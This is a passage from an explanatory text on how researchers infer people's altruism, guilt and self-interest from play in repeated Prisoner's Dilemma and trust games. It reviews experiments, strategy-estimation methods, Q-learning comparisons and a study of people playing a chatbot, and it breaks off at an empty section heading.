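People cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more. They also cooperate more when the game is likely to last longer, with one tiny exception. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the table, two selfish grim-trigger players are in equilibrium if γ is at least (50 − R)/25, which is 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 for the three values of R. Only the top left cell has a γ below its threshold, and people cooperated least there.

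Even when cooperation can be an equilibrium, people may rarely cooperate. They did so only 19% of the time when R was 32 and γ was 0.75. One reason is that cooperating is risky. Suppose a selfish Ana is choosing between grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks Ben is making the same choice. With these values, grim trigger is better for her only if she thinks Ben is at least 81% likely to choose it. If R rises to 40, 27% is enough. Economists call this threshold the size of the "basin of attraction" of constant defection. Kasberger and colleagues report that Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found less cooperation where the threshold was higher.

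The threshold doesn't fully explain how much people cooperated. When R was 32 and γ was 0.9, the threshold was only 22%, but the cooperation rate was 36%, compared with 60% when the threshold was 27%. People also had less to gain with the lower threshold, because mutual cooperation paid only 7 points more than mutual defection instead of 15.

Raising R also reduces the points a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. When R is 32, Ana gives up 18 points and her partner gains 20, so she needs a λ above 0.9 to cooperate in a single round. When R is 48, she gives up 2 points and her partner gains 36, so a λ of 0.06 is enough. Both altruism and self-interest can explain why cooperation rises from left to right in the table. The rise from top to bottom is harder to explain by altruism alone, because the points she gives up by cooperating in a round stay the same.

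These averages include people's first games, when some may not yet have understood the incentives. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. A researcher who used only the early games would probably overestimate altruism.

### Estimating the shares of known strategies

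The usual way to get from moves to strategies is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in the same 2011 paper. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each player uses one of them throughout, but makes the wrong move with probability ε. If a strategy matches m of a player's moves and misses n, the probability of her record under that strategy is

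(1 − ε)^m · ε^n

The researcher averages these probabilities over the listed strategies, weighting each strategy by its share of the population. The researcher then estimates the shares and ε by finding the values that make all the players' records together most probable.

Suppose Ana and Ben play ten rounds, and Ben defects only in the fourth and Ana only in the fifth. Tit-for-tat matches all ten of Ana's moves. Constant cooperation misses one, because she retaliated in round five. Win-stay lose-shift also misses one, because it would have defected again in round six after her defection succeeded. Grim trigger misses five, and constant defection misses nine. If ε is 0.1 and the five strategies are equally common, Ana is 82% likely to be playing tit-for-tat and 9% likely to be playing each of the two strategies that miss one move.

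If neither player had defected, the four cooperative strategies would fit Ana's choices equally well. The method would then divide Ana's probability among them according to their shares in the population, so the split would depend entirely on what other players did.

This model of mistakes is cruder than the softmax rule because it gives every wrong move the same probability ε, whether the move loses the player 1 point or 100. So the method doesn't use what mistakes can show about the player's values.

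For human players, the method usually finds constant defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the experiments with γ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, Kasberger and colleagues estimate that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their longer-memory variants account for 83% to 95% of players. Win-stay lose-shift, which does well in simulations where players make mistakes, hardly appears.

These shares depend on which strategies are on the list. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) estimated that tit-for-tat and constant defection accounted for more than 80% of play. But Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018) point out in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games* that Breitmoser later showed that semi-grim, a strategy missing from the list, fitted the data better. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. If only one player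 cooperated, she cooperates with the same intermediate probability whichever player it was.

Whether people play tit-for-tat or semi-grim affects what the reward function should include. After a round in which only one player defected, a tit-for-tat player defects if her partner was the defector and cooperates if she was, while a semi-grim player is equally likely to cooperate in either case. A researcher who added a taste for reciprocity to the reward function because tit-for-tat seemed common might be explaining behavior that people don't show.

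### Letting the data build the strategy

Engle-Warnick and colleagues modeled each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states, instead of using a list of named strategies. Each state has its own probability of cooperating, and rules determine how the machine moves between states after each outcome. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's last move determines the next state.

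They used Bayesian inference to estimate how many types of machine the population contained, which player used which type, and how each type worked. Their prior allowed one to three types with one to three states each. They gave equal prior probability to all transition rules for a given number of states, and favoured machines that nearly always make the same move in a given state. They used a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler to explore the possible combinations.

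The first test of the method used eight simulated players, four using grim trigger and four using tit-for-tat, each with a 15% chance of making the wrong move. With the number of types set to two, the method sorted the players correctly with 99.5% probability. It was worse at inferring the number of types, and assigned a 77% probability to three.

The experiment had 44 student participants, but the analysis covers only the first session, which had eight players. Each played twenty games with γ = 0.8 and made about 100 choices. The method gave a probability near zero that the students all played the same way. It gave a 72% probability that there were three types, but this is weak evidence for a third type, since the method gave a similar result when there were only two.

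In the two-type model, an estimated 61% of players began cautiously, cooperating 42% of the time. They then moved towards almost constant cooperation or defection depending on what their partner did, sometimes waiting for a second cooperation or defection before switching. The other 39% also copied their partner but nearly always opened with a defection. Neither type punished defection harshly enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

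Eight students are too few to show how common these types are elsewhere. The method also assumes that each student used the same machine in all twenty games, so it would treat learning as part of the machine or as noise. The cautious opening is still interesting because none of the five familiar strategies includes one. A selfish player might open cautiously if she was unsure about her partner.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set no limit on the number of states. Their prior gives small machines higher probability but allows larger ones if they fit the data better. They tested the method on simulated players facing random opponents, sometimes with 20% of the moves corrupted by noise. It could often predict a player's next move before identifying the player's strategy, because several candidate strategies implied the same move.

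The method was then applied to the 41 pairs in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 data whose games lasted at least ten rounds. Constant defection was the most common strategy when R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, was low, and constant cooperation became more common as R rose. Tit-for-tat was rare, although Dal Bó and Fréchette's own analysis had found a lot of it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Many of the 41 pairs either cooperated in every round or defected in every round. Tit-for-tat fits such a record no better than a one-state machine, so the preference for simple machines selects the one-state machine. The frequency method combines a player's games with several partners, some of whom are likely to have defected. Which strategy a player uses affects what we would infer about their values, since an unconditional cooperator looks kind, while a tit-for-tat player may just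 be selfish and patient.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that the same play can fit more than one strategy. Suppose Ana cooperates for four rounds and Ben defects in the fourth. Ana's moves fit both constant cooperation and "tit-for-two-tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row. They think we would intuitively judge tit-for-two-tats more likely, and suggest a prior that takes the payoffs into account, for example by favouring strategies that earn more. Such a prior seems reasonable for predicting Ana's next move, but it assumes that she wants points, and a researcher studying her reward function is trying to find out whether she does.

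In one pair that played for 23 rounds, most of the probability went to machines with three or more states. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues conclude that people's strategies are more complex than current theory suggests. The players may instead have changed their strategies during the game, since a machine can represent such a change by adding states.

### A hundred rounds with one partner

Games with γ = 0.8 last five rounds on average, which is too short to show whether a player's strategy settles. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), people played 100 rounds without being told the number in advance. Ninety-two participants kept the same partner throughout, and 96 changed partners every round. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

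The researchers first grouped players by how often they had experienced each of the game's four outcomes, then divided each group by how its members responded to those outcomes. They fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup, with states inferred from the players' moves. The model could move to a new state but never return to an old one, so it could represent players who changed their approach during the game.

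Of the 92 players with fixed partners, 30 experienced mostly mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. Among those who changed partners, two groups of 38 experienced mostly mutual defection, while a group of 20 experienced more cooperation. In a questionnaire, 80% of the players with fixed partners said the other player's last move had influenced them, compared with 52% of those who changed partners.

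Montero-Porras and colleagues describe the players with fixed partners as sorting themselves into cooperators and defectors. But two people who play only each other have identical counts of mutual cooperation and identical counts of mutual defection, so the first stage tends to put them in the same group even if their strategies differ. Someone inclined to cooperate could be grouped with the defectors because their partner kept defecting.

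The results over time are more useful for inferring values. Many players tried different moves in the first 25 rounds and then settled into a pattern. The cooperative group contained two subgroups, one that mainly copied the partner, as in tit-for-tat, and one that was more forgiving and tried to restart cooperation after mutual defection. Both subgroups cooperated after round 25, so the later rounds, which make up three quarters of the data, contain almost nothing that distinguishes them. Patterns could also change late, as when two participants who had defected on each other through the middle fifty rounds began to cooperate in the last 25.

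### Playing against a chatbot

Anwar and Georgalos studied whether people use different strategies with a machine than with other people. They had 234 people play seven games each, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and γ = 0.8. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew it. Some could chat with it before each game or before every round. Another group played other people and chatted before every round. The table gives the human players' cooperation rates and estimated strategy shares.

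| | Chatbot, no chat | Chatbot, chat before each game | Chatbot, chat before every round | Human, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
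| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

A single conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated slightly more with the chatbot than with other people, but the gap had nearly disappeared by the last three games.

The strategy shares suggest that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the chatbot. Anwar and Georgalos warn against reading this too literally. Only moves after a defection can distinguish the cooperative strategies, and just 16% of rounds in the chatbot games with chat followed a defection, compared with 29% in the games between people. The drop in tit-for-tat from 40% to zero is statistically clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation is less certain. The chatbot games with chat also took place at a different university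 from the other two sets of games, although the students were similar.

The method assigned 40% of players to tit-for-tat, but the messages players sent each other give little support to this estimate. In the games between people, none of the messages stated a tit-for-tat rule. These players may have followed the rule without mentioning it, or they may have been doing something else that looked the same over a few short games.

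In the games without chat, the chatbot played much like a tit-for-tat player and almost never defected first. Against tit-for-tat with these payoffs, a player can expect 150 points per game by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting. Yet the estimates imply that 40% of people always defected, which is puzzling because they were giving up money.

Several reward functions could explain this. A selfish player would defect if she expected the chatbot to defect whatever she did, or if she considered only the current round. A competitive player with λ = −1 would defect because a single successful defection would put her ahead. Telling these players that the chatbot plays tit-for-tat should change only the behaviour of the selfish player who expected it to defect whatever she did.

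In the conversations, the chatbot often stated its rule, and constant defection almost disappeared. This suggests that many of the defectors had wrong expectations rather than hostile or short-sighted preferences. But people also made promises, and some may have cooperated to keep their word.

### One reward, several strategies

With human players, nobody can check an inferred reward against the true one. Kasberger and colleagues also studied Q-learning algorithms, whose reward is known to be exactly their own points. These algorithms estimate the Q-value of each action in each state by trial and error. For each combination of R and γ in the first table, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms until each pair's strategies stopped changing or the pair had played a billion rounds.

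With the standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all twelve combinations, and the difference was significant in eight. The largest gap was at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, where people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms less than 1%. When the algorithms experimented more during training, they cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48, but did worse in many other cases. The averages aren't fully comparable, because those for people include early games and those for the algorithms cover only play after training.

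The algorithms also used different strategies. Besides tit-for-tat, they often learned win-stay lose-shift and a strategy that the researchers call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two algorithms that use win-shift lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the researchers trained ten algorithms together and kept changing the pairs, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. The reward and payoffs were unchanged, so the change in strategy came from how the algorithms were paired and trained.

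An observer who didn't know the algorithms' reward could easily infer the wrong one. Suppose two of them play win-shift lose-shift with R = 48. After a mutual defection, both cooperate and earn 48 points, but either could earn 50 by defecting again, and both would defect in the following round either way. Cooperating is therefore a mistake for a player who wants only points, though it is the right move for one with λ = 0.1, who would give up 2 points so that her partner could gain 36. An observer who assumes the algorithms plan well would conclude that they are slightly altruistic.

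Strategy estimates can still help infer rewards. If Ana's own games don't show how her partner would have responded to a defection, estimates from hundreds of other players indicate how a typical partner would respond.

Engle-Warnick and colleagues also suggest comparing what an inferred strategy earns against the whole population with what the best reply would earn. If Ana's strategy earns as much as the best reply, selfishness is enough to explain it, though she may also be kind. If it earns much less, she values something besides points, misjudges her partners or plans badly.

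## Do people cooperate because they care or because it pays?

In many repeated games, players earn more by cooperating, so both kind and self-interested players do it. Some economists have therefore measured how generous the same people are when they can't gain from generosity. Others have told players which round is the last and looked at who still cooperates in it.

### Generosity outside the game

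In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people, mostly students from around Boston, play a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, so players couldn't be sure that a partner's defection was deliberate. When the partner gained only 3 units, constant defection was the only equilibrium for selfish players. With larger gains, they could also sustain some cooperation in equilibrium.

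Afterwards, 240 of the players took part in a dictator game. Each divided $6 between themselves and a stranger whom the researchers would recruit later and who could not respond. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

If altruism drives cooperation, the givers should have cooperated more in the repeated game. They cooperated more by an estimated 16 percentage points in conditions where selfish players could not sustain cooperation. In the other conditions, the estimated difference was only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to defect all the time.

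This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 16-point estimate comes from 72 people in three sessions, and the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant only after the researchers control for characteristics such as age and gender. The dictator game also measures altruism imprecisely. Giving away a dollar costs a dollar, so a player with a fixed λ keeps everything unless λ is above 1. But a player with a λ of 0.9 would cooperate in all four conditions, even in a single round, because the most demanding condition requires only λ > 2/3. Some people who gave nothing may therefore have cared quite a lot about their partners.

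Dreber and colleagues also calculated which strategies would be best for players with different preferences, given how everyone else played. A λ of 0.22 fitted the condition with the smallest benefit fairly well, because it made the common cooperative strategies about as attractive as defection. But when the partner gained 8 units, the best strategies under the same λ were to cooperate constantly or to retaliate only after three defections in a row. Only 6% and 9% of players used those strategies, while 23% always defected and earned less money than most of the cooperators. Inequity aversion didn't explain play in the three more cooperative conditions either. With an envy of 2 and a guilt of 0.6, applied to total earnings, the best strategy there was to open with a defection and then copy the partner, which at most 5% of players did.

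In a questionnaire, at least three quarters of players rated earning points in the long run above helping the other person as a reason to cooperate. Self-interest also seems to explain most of the variation in cooperation between conditions. But players who said they wanted to avoid upsetting their partner cooperated more in every condition.

### A selfish reason to look kind

Cooperation in a game with a known last round does not necessarily mean that players care about each other. Backward induction implies that selfish players should defect from the start, but *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that they may cooperate if they are unsure what kind of person they are facing.

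Suppose a selfish Ana is about to play ten rounds with Ben. She thinks there is a probability p that he is a reciprocator, who will cooperate until she defects, and that otherwise he will always defect. She considers two plans:

- If she always defects, she earns 5 + 9 = 14 points from a reciprocator and 10 from a defector.
- If she cooperates for as long as Ben does but defects in round ten, she earns 27 + 5 = 32 from a reciprocator and 0 + 9 = 9 from a defector.

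Ana risks 1 point to gain 18 by cooperating, so cooperating is the better plan if p is above 1/19, or about 5%. A selfish Ben has a similar reason to cooperate. If he defects early, Ana learns that he isn't a reciprocator and stops cooperating. This threat weakens near the end because he has fewer rounds left in which to profit from her trust, so selfish players eventually defect.

A few real reciprocators, or just the belief that they exist, can therefore make many selfish people cooperate. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by varying whether players could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic. The results strongly supported the reputation argument, but also suggested that people bring some "homemade altruism" to the laboratory, a tendency to cooperate that the experiment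 didn't create. Players' beliefs about how many opponents were altruistic seemed to match the actual number. If that holds generally, a researcher who lacks data on Ana's beliefs could approximate them from how the population behaves.

Later evidence from games of fixed length fits this account. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) analyses earlier experiments and a new one. Early cooperation depended on the game's parameters, which it shouldn't if players used backward induction. Most players came to return cooperation up to a certain round and then defect.

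### Who still cooperates in the last round?

Players gain nothing from a good reputation in the last round, so cooperation there should reveal concern for the partner. But when both players move at once, Ana may defect in that round even if she cares about Ben, because she expects him to defect.

Reuben and Suetens (2012) removed this uncertainty in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*. In their game, one player moved first and a responder replied. The payoffs were 33, 22, 15 and 10, and the chance of another round was 0.60, just below the 0.61 that selfish players need to sustain cooperation. In the main version, both players made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. The responder also chose a reply to each move the first player might make. These choices showed what a responder would do in the last round, knowing that the first player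 had cooperated.

The experiment had 180 participants at Tilburg University. Only 60 played the main version, 30 of them as responders, and the table describes those 30. The other 120 played simpler versions, which showed no significant effect of asking for conditional choices.

| Responder's plan | Share of plans | Share of responders' cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | 0% |
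| Return cooperation, but defect if the round is the last | 33% | 57% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other plans | 13% | 12% |

More than half of the cooperation was what Reuben and Suetens call reputation building, which means returning cooperation until the last round. This was a reasonable plan for a selfish player because its expected payoff was 48.0 points, against 48.1 for constant defection. Under some simplifying assumptions, it becomes the better plan if more than 2.8% of first players are genuine reciprocators. That threshold is so low partly because the chance of another round was almost high enough to sustain cooperation without any reciprocators.

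Averaged over both players, cooperation fell from 48% in earlier rounds to 15% in the last, a drop of 33 percentage points. Reuben and Suetens attribute 19 of these points to first players who expected the responder to defect, and 14 to responders who had cooperated only for strategic reasons. Responders' reactions to the extra defections explain less than 1 point. In an ordinary game where both players move at once, an observer couldn't separate these causes and might mistake a player who expects defection for a selfish one.

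The responders who defected only in the last round needn't be entirely selfish either. A responder who returns cooperation in that round gives up 11 points so that the other player gains 12. If her altruism weight λ is fixed, she does this only when λ is above 0.92. Someone with a λ of 0.5, which most people would call generous, would defect.

Replies to defectors give a tighter limit on unconditional altruism. A responder who cooperates with a defector gives up 5 points and the other player gains 18, so a λ of 0.28 is enough to justify cooperating. Only about 6% of responders' last-round plans included cooperating with a defector, so unconditional altruism above that level seems rare. Concern that depends on what the partner does is harder to rule out. In 16% of last-round plans, the responder cooperated with a cooperator but not with a defector, which fits a guilt above 0.48. A responder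 with a guilt of 0.3 would have made the same last-round choices as a selfish one.

A test can detect weaker concern for the other player if it varies the size of the sacrifice. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) uses a repeated "veto game". In each round, the computer proposes an amount for each player, between −100 and 100, and the two amounts add up to between 0 and 100. Both players must accept, or both get nothing. Often one player has to accept a loss for the other to gain, as a cooperator does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the size of the loss changes from round to round.

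The 132 participants were students at New York University, and each played ten games. Each game began with six guaranteed rounds, in which the stakes shrank by a fifth each round. It then continued with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Some participants changed partners after every game, and others kept the same one. In some sessions, the researchers announced the last round of each game just before it began.

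Participants who changed partners and knew when they were in the last round accepted 19% of losing proposals before that round and 11% in it. Those who kept the same partner accepted 23% before it and 24% in it. They had a reason to stay generous, because they usually played another game with the same person. Behavior in the last round is therefore informative only if the two players will not meet again.

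These rates can be converted into an altruism weight, λ. In a true last round, an altruist accepts a loss if λ times her partner's gain exceeds the loss. Because the proposals were spread evenly over the permitted range, the share of losing proposals she accepts equals λ, for any λ between 0 and 1. The last-round rate of 11% therefore implies an average λ of about 0.11. Applying the same rule to the earlier rounds would give 0.19, about 70% too high. Both figures are rough, because the last-round rate comes from 98 decisions by 28 people and the calculation counts any mistaken acceptance as altruism.

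Cabral and colleagues also analysed each participant separately. For 98 of the 132, only their own amount had a statistically significant effect on whether they accepted. Another 26 also responded to the partner's amount, and about five responded to how kind the partner had been earlier. The researchers call the 98 "strictly selfish", but some of them may have cared about their partner too weakly for the effect to be detected in about a hundred decisions. But participants on average accepted smaller losses than selfish players could have. In the equilibrium the researchers find most natural, selfish players accept losses of up to 27, and if one player breaks the pattern, the partner refuses all further losses. If the partner instead refuses every proposal, selfish players could accept losses of up to 88. Participants' average limits ranged from about 10 to 19 across the four treatments.

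Past kindness did have an indirect effect. In one group with fixed partners, people whose partner had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) still favour forward-looking self-interest as the main explanation, but also report "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior". Jacobson and Petrie (2013), in *Favor Trading*, read the experiment as evidence for both strategic and other-regarding motives, which seems fair.

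Players themselves may distinguish kind cooperation from calculated cooperation. *You always meet twice* describes a trust game in which some pairs knew they would meet again and others found out only afterwards. People expected their partners to reciprocate strategically, and rewarded reciprocity that could not have been strategic.

### Could it be confusion?

Besides kindness and calculation, some cooperation may come from misunderstanding the payoffs or from applying habits from everyday life, where people usually meet again. An inference method that assumes people plan well would wrongly attribute such cooperation to altruism.

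In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) looked for this by making reputation building unprofitable whatever the responder believed. Their game had one certain round and a 50% chance of a second. The payoffs were 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 9 for cooperating with a defector. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 37 in one version and 30 in the other. Even if the first player was sure to reciprocate, a responder who returned cooperation once and then defected would expect to earn 0.5 points less than one who always defected in the first version, and 7.5 points less in the second.

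The 142 students played the game once and then 15 more times with changing partners. In the last five games, 19% of responders' plans in the first version were to return cooperation and then defect, compared with 6% in the second. In each version, 14% of plans were to return cooperation in both rounds.

Random confusion doesn't explain this pattern well. Defecting in the first round and reciprocating in the second would have earned more than reputation building, but only 3% of plans did this. Reputation building also became slightly more common with practice, while most other cooperative plans became rarer. Reuben and Suetens suggest that these players either protected their reputation out of habit or felt a little guilt. A responder who is sure that the first player reciprocates would choose reputation building if her guilt were between 0.03 and 0.31 in the first version, or between 0.37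 and 0.48 in the second. Their data can't separate habit from guilt, but they show that cooperating until the end and then defecting is not by itself proof of rational self-interest.

Games against computer programs can help separate caring from self-interest, because cooperating with a program benefits nobody else. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with robot opponents, reports that some people made the strategic error of cooperating again after defecting. It links such errors to cognitive differences between people, and links a persistent bias towards cooperation to non-cognitive differences. Concern for the opponent's earnings cannot explain either the errors or the bias. A researcher could use cooperation with programs as a baseline and measure how much more people cooperate when a person benefits.

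Still, most players in these experiments seem to have understood what they were doing. In the 2012 Tilburg experiment, participants answered control questions before playing, and from the first round they planned to cooperate much less if that round was the last. In the veto game, about 94% of decisions fit a simple cutoff on the player's own amount. Confusion can also reduce cooperation. Dreber and colleagues think that many constant defectors had not learned that cooperating would earn them more. If Ana always defects, she never sees how her partners would have responded to cooperation.

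### How large is the error?

Suppose Ana is selfish (λ = 0) and Ben plays tit-for-tat, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Ana cooperates 67% of the time when Ben is about to cooperate. An analyst who treats each round as a separate game misses the future benefit of cooperating, and so has to infer λ = 0.9 to explain this rate.

The experiments suggest smaller but still serious errors for real players. In the Tilburg experiment, responders returned cooperation 48% of the time when the game was going to continue and 21% of the time when it wasn't. An analyst who took 48% as the share of people willing to return cooperation for its own sake would overestimate that share by a factor of more than two. Even removing future rounds may not be enough to isolate this willingness. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, 2014) used a game in which people could avoid the situation, and found that ignoring external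 motives, such as social pressure, leads researchers to overestimate altruism and fairness significantly.

A few well-chosen rounds give more evidence about a player's preferences than many ordinary ones. In the earlier example with two candidates, each cooperative choice in the middle of the game multiplied the odds that Ana was altruistic by 1.3. If she cooperates in an announced last round, knowing that Ben will too, the odds rise by a factor of about 6, which is roughly the effect of seven cooperative choices in the middle of the game. Games in which selfish players can't sustain cooperation are also useful, as are replies to a move the player has already seen.

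The payoffs in those rounds also matter. If being kind means giving up a lot of points, as in the Tilburg game, most moderately kind people will defect and look selfish. A last round in which Ana could give up 2 points for Ben to gain 12 would show whether her λ is above 0.17.

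## What if players learn, or hold wrong beliefs, while they play?

Suppose Ben defects in every round, but a selfish Ana is convinced that he plays tit-for-tat and treats each defection as a slip. She expects him to cooperate in return if she cooperates, so with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 she cooperates in 72% of rounds (67% of the time after she cooperated and 85% after she defected). An observer who assumes that she knows Ben's strategy would conclude that she is giving up points for his sake, and would infer λ = 0.48 instead of the true value of zero.

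A real Ana would start to doubt that Ben plays tit-for-tat. Suppose she is 90% sure of it at first, thinks that otherwise he always defects, and expects either kind of player to make the wrong move one time in ten. If she cooperates twice and he defects both times, her confidence drops to 50% after the first round and 10% after the second, and she has little reason left to cooperate. The observer, who thinks she knew all along that Ben always defects, takes her two cooperative moves as evidence of altruism at odds of about 12 to 1. If she defected in the third round, that would cancel the evidence, but many experimental games end before then.

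Most people's beliefs are more accurate than Ana's. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked people playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma what they expected the other player to do. The answers were generally accurate, varied a lot between people, and helped explain their strategies. But the errors were systematic. In a working-paper version, Aoyagi and colleagues describe players as too pessimistic early in games with no fixed end and too optimistic late in games with a known end. A selfish player who is too optimistic about how long Ben will cooperate keeps cooperating too long, and so looks kinder than she is. The 2021 version adds that people overestimated how many others used their own strategy and underestimated how many used less cooperative ones. If so, selfish players who cooperate tend to expect too much reciprocity, which makes them look like altruists.

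### The repeated trust game

The fullest models of players who learn about each other come from the repeated trust game. Suppose Ana, the investor, and Ben, the trustee, play ten rounds. In each round, Ana receives 20 units and sends Ben any part of them. Ben receives three times what she sends and returns as much of it as he likes. If she sends a and he returns b, she earns 20 − a + b and he earns 3a − b.

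If Ana sends everything, Ben has 60 units, and if he returns 30, they have 30 each. If she sends nothing, she has 20 and he has none. Two selfish players who reason backwards from the tenth round never exchange anything, since Ben would keep whatever he got in that round. Real players usually exchange a lot.

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can gain from cooperating and either can exploit the other. But Ben sees Ana's move before he chooses, both players choose from a range of amounts, and only Ana can opt out by keeping her money.

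### Players who model each other

Researchers analyse this game with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. It is partially observable because a player cannot see the whole state and has to act on a probability distribution over it, and interactive because the hidden part includes the other player's preferences and beliefs. Ana doesn't know how much guilt Ben feels about being ahead, so she starts with equal probabilities for a few levels of guilt and revises them after each of his moves. Researchers describe each player with three numbers.

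Guilt works as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, without envy. In the last round, returning one unit costs Ben 1 and reduces his lead by 2, so he wants to share only if his guilt is above 0.5. Everyone above that threshold behaves much alike, so three values (0, 0.4 and 1) cover the range fairly well.

A player's level of reasoning is how far she thinks about her partner's thinking. The simplest players, below level 0, consider only the current round and never learn. A level-0 player learns about her partner's guilt but assumes that the partner is one of these simplest players. A level-1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and is therefore learning about her, which gives her a reason to manage her reputation. A level-2 player assumes that her partner is at level 1 and is therefore managing a reputation.

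The planning horizon is the number of future rounds a player considers. The player chooses by the softmax rule, using Q-values that account for how both players' beliefs will change.

The modelled players learn more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Each type of partner starts with a score of 1, and after each move the partner makes, a type's score rises by the probability of that type making it. If Ben makes a return that has probability 0.6 for a guilty trustee, 0.3 for a middling one and 0.1 for a selfish one, Ana's probability that he is guilty rises from 33% to 40%. Exact Bayesian updating would raise it to 60%.

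### Classifying 200 players

Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, were the first to use such a model to infer players' preferences and beliefs from real trust-game records. They assumed a selfish investor, gave the trustee a guilt of either 0.3 or 0.7, and allowed reasoning levels 0, 1 and 2. For each combination of guilt, level and starting beliefs, they calculated the probability of the player's ten choices and kept the most probable combination.

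In one simulated game, the investor sends 15 units and a low-guilt trustee returns 30. The investor then raises the probability that the trustee is the kinder type from 50% to about 75%, and sends the full 20 in the next round. The trustee returns less, the investor reduces the investment, and the trustee makes generous returns in rounds five and seven to regain the investor's trust. An observer who treated each return as a sign of kindness would misjudge this trustee for much of the game.

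Ray and colleagues applied the model to 48 pairs of students who played anonymously and 54 pairs who had met. It classified 48% of the anonymous trustees as cooperative, but only 30% of those who had met their investor. Consistent with this, investors got back 120% of what they had sent in the anonymous games and 109% when the pair had met.

They also classified 450 simulated pairs whose guilt differed from the two values in the model. The method usually identified correctly whether the trustee was kind, but it overestimated the trustee's level of reasoning. It often classified low-guilt trustees as level 2 because they return a lot at first to coax the investor.

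### Planning more than two rounds ahead

Planning in this game takes a lot of computation. Even with each player's options reduced to five, a round has up to 25 outcomes, so seven rounds can unfold in about six billion ways, and the beliefs change along each of them. Hula, Montague and Dayan's *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (2015) replaced the full calculation with sampling. The algorithm draws a type of partner from the player's current beliefs, plays the game forward against that type and records the total. It repeats this thousands of times, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. For players who plan two rounds ahead, this was 200 times as fast as the earlier method, and it made planning seven rounds ahead practical.

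A selfish or moderately guilty trustee who plans seven rounds ahead can build up trust and exploit it gradually, while one who plans only two rounds ahead keeps too much too early, and the investor stops sending money. In one simulated pairing, a far-sighted level-1 trustee exploited a short-sighted level-2 investor for almost the whole game, even though the investor could in principle detect the exploitation.

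Hula and colleagues tested whether ten rounds are enough to recover the parameters by simulating 2,025 games and trying to infer the values they had used. They recovered guilt reliably and slightly overestimated the trustees' level of reasoning. The planning horizon was the hardest to recover. A far-sighted investor often looked short-sighted when paired with a short-sighted trustee, because planning ahead with such a partner gained the investor nothing.

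This matters for Hula and colleagues' results on real people. They analysed 195 pairs in which a healthy investor played one of several kinds of trustee. Investors seemed to plan less far ahead with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, or who came from poorer backgrounds, than with the anonymous comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that these investors may really have stopped planning because the partner was erratic, or that the method may have failed to detect their planning. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* used the same kind of model and reports longer horizons among adults who had taken part in an early-childhood programme. Such comparisons depend on the groups having similar partners.

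The fit was modest. The model gave the option that a player actually chose a typical probability of 31%, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Adding risk and irritation

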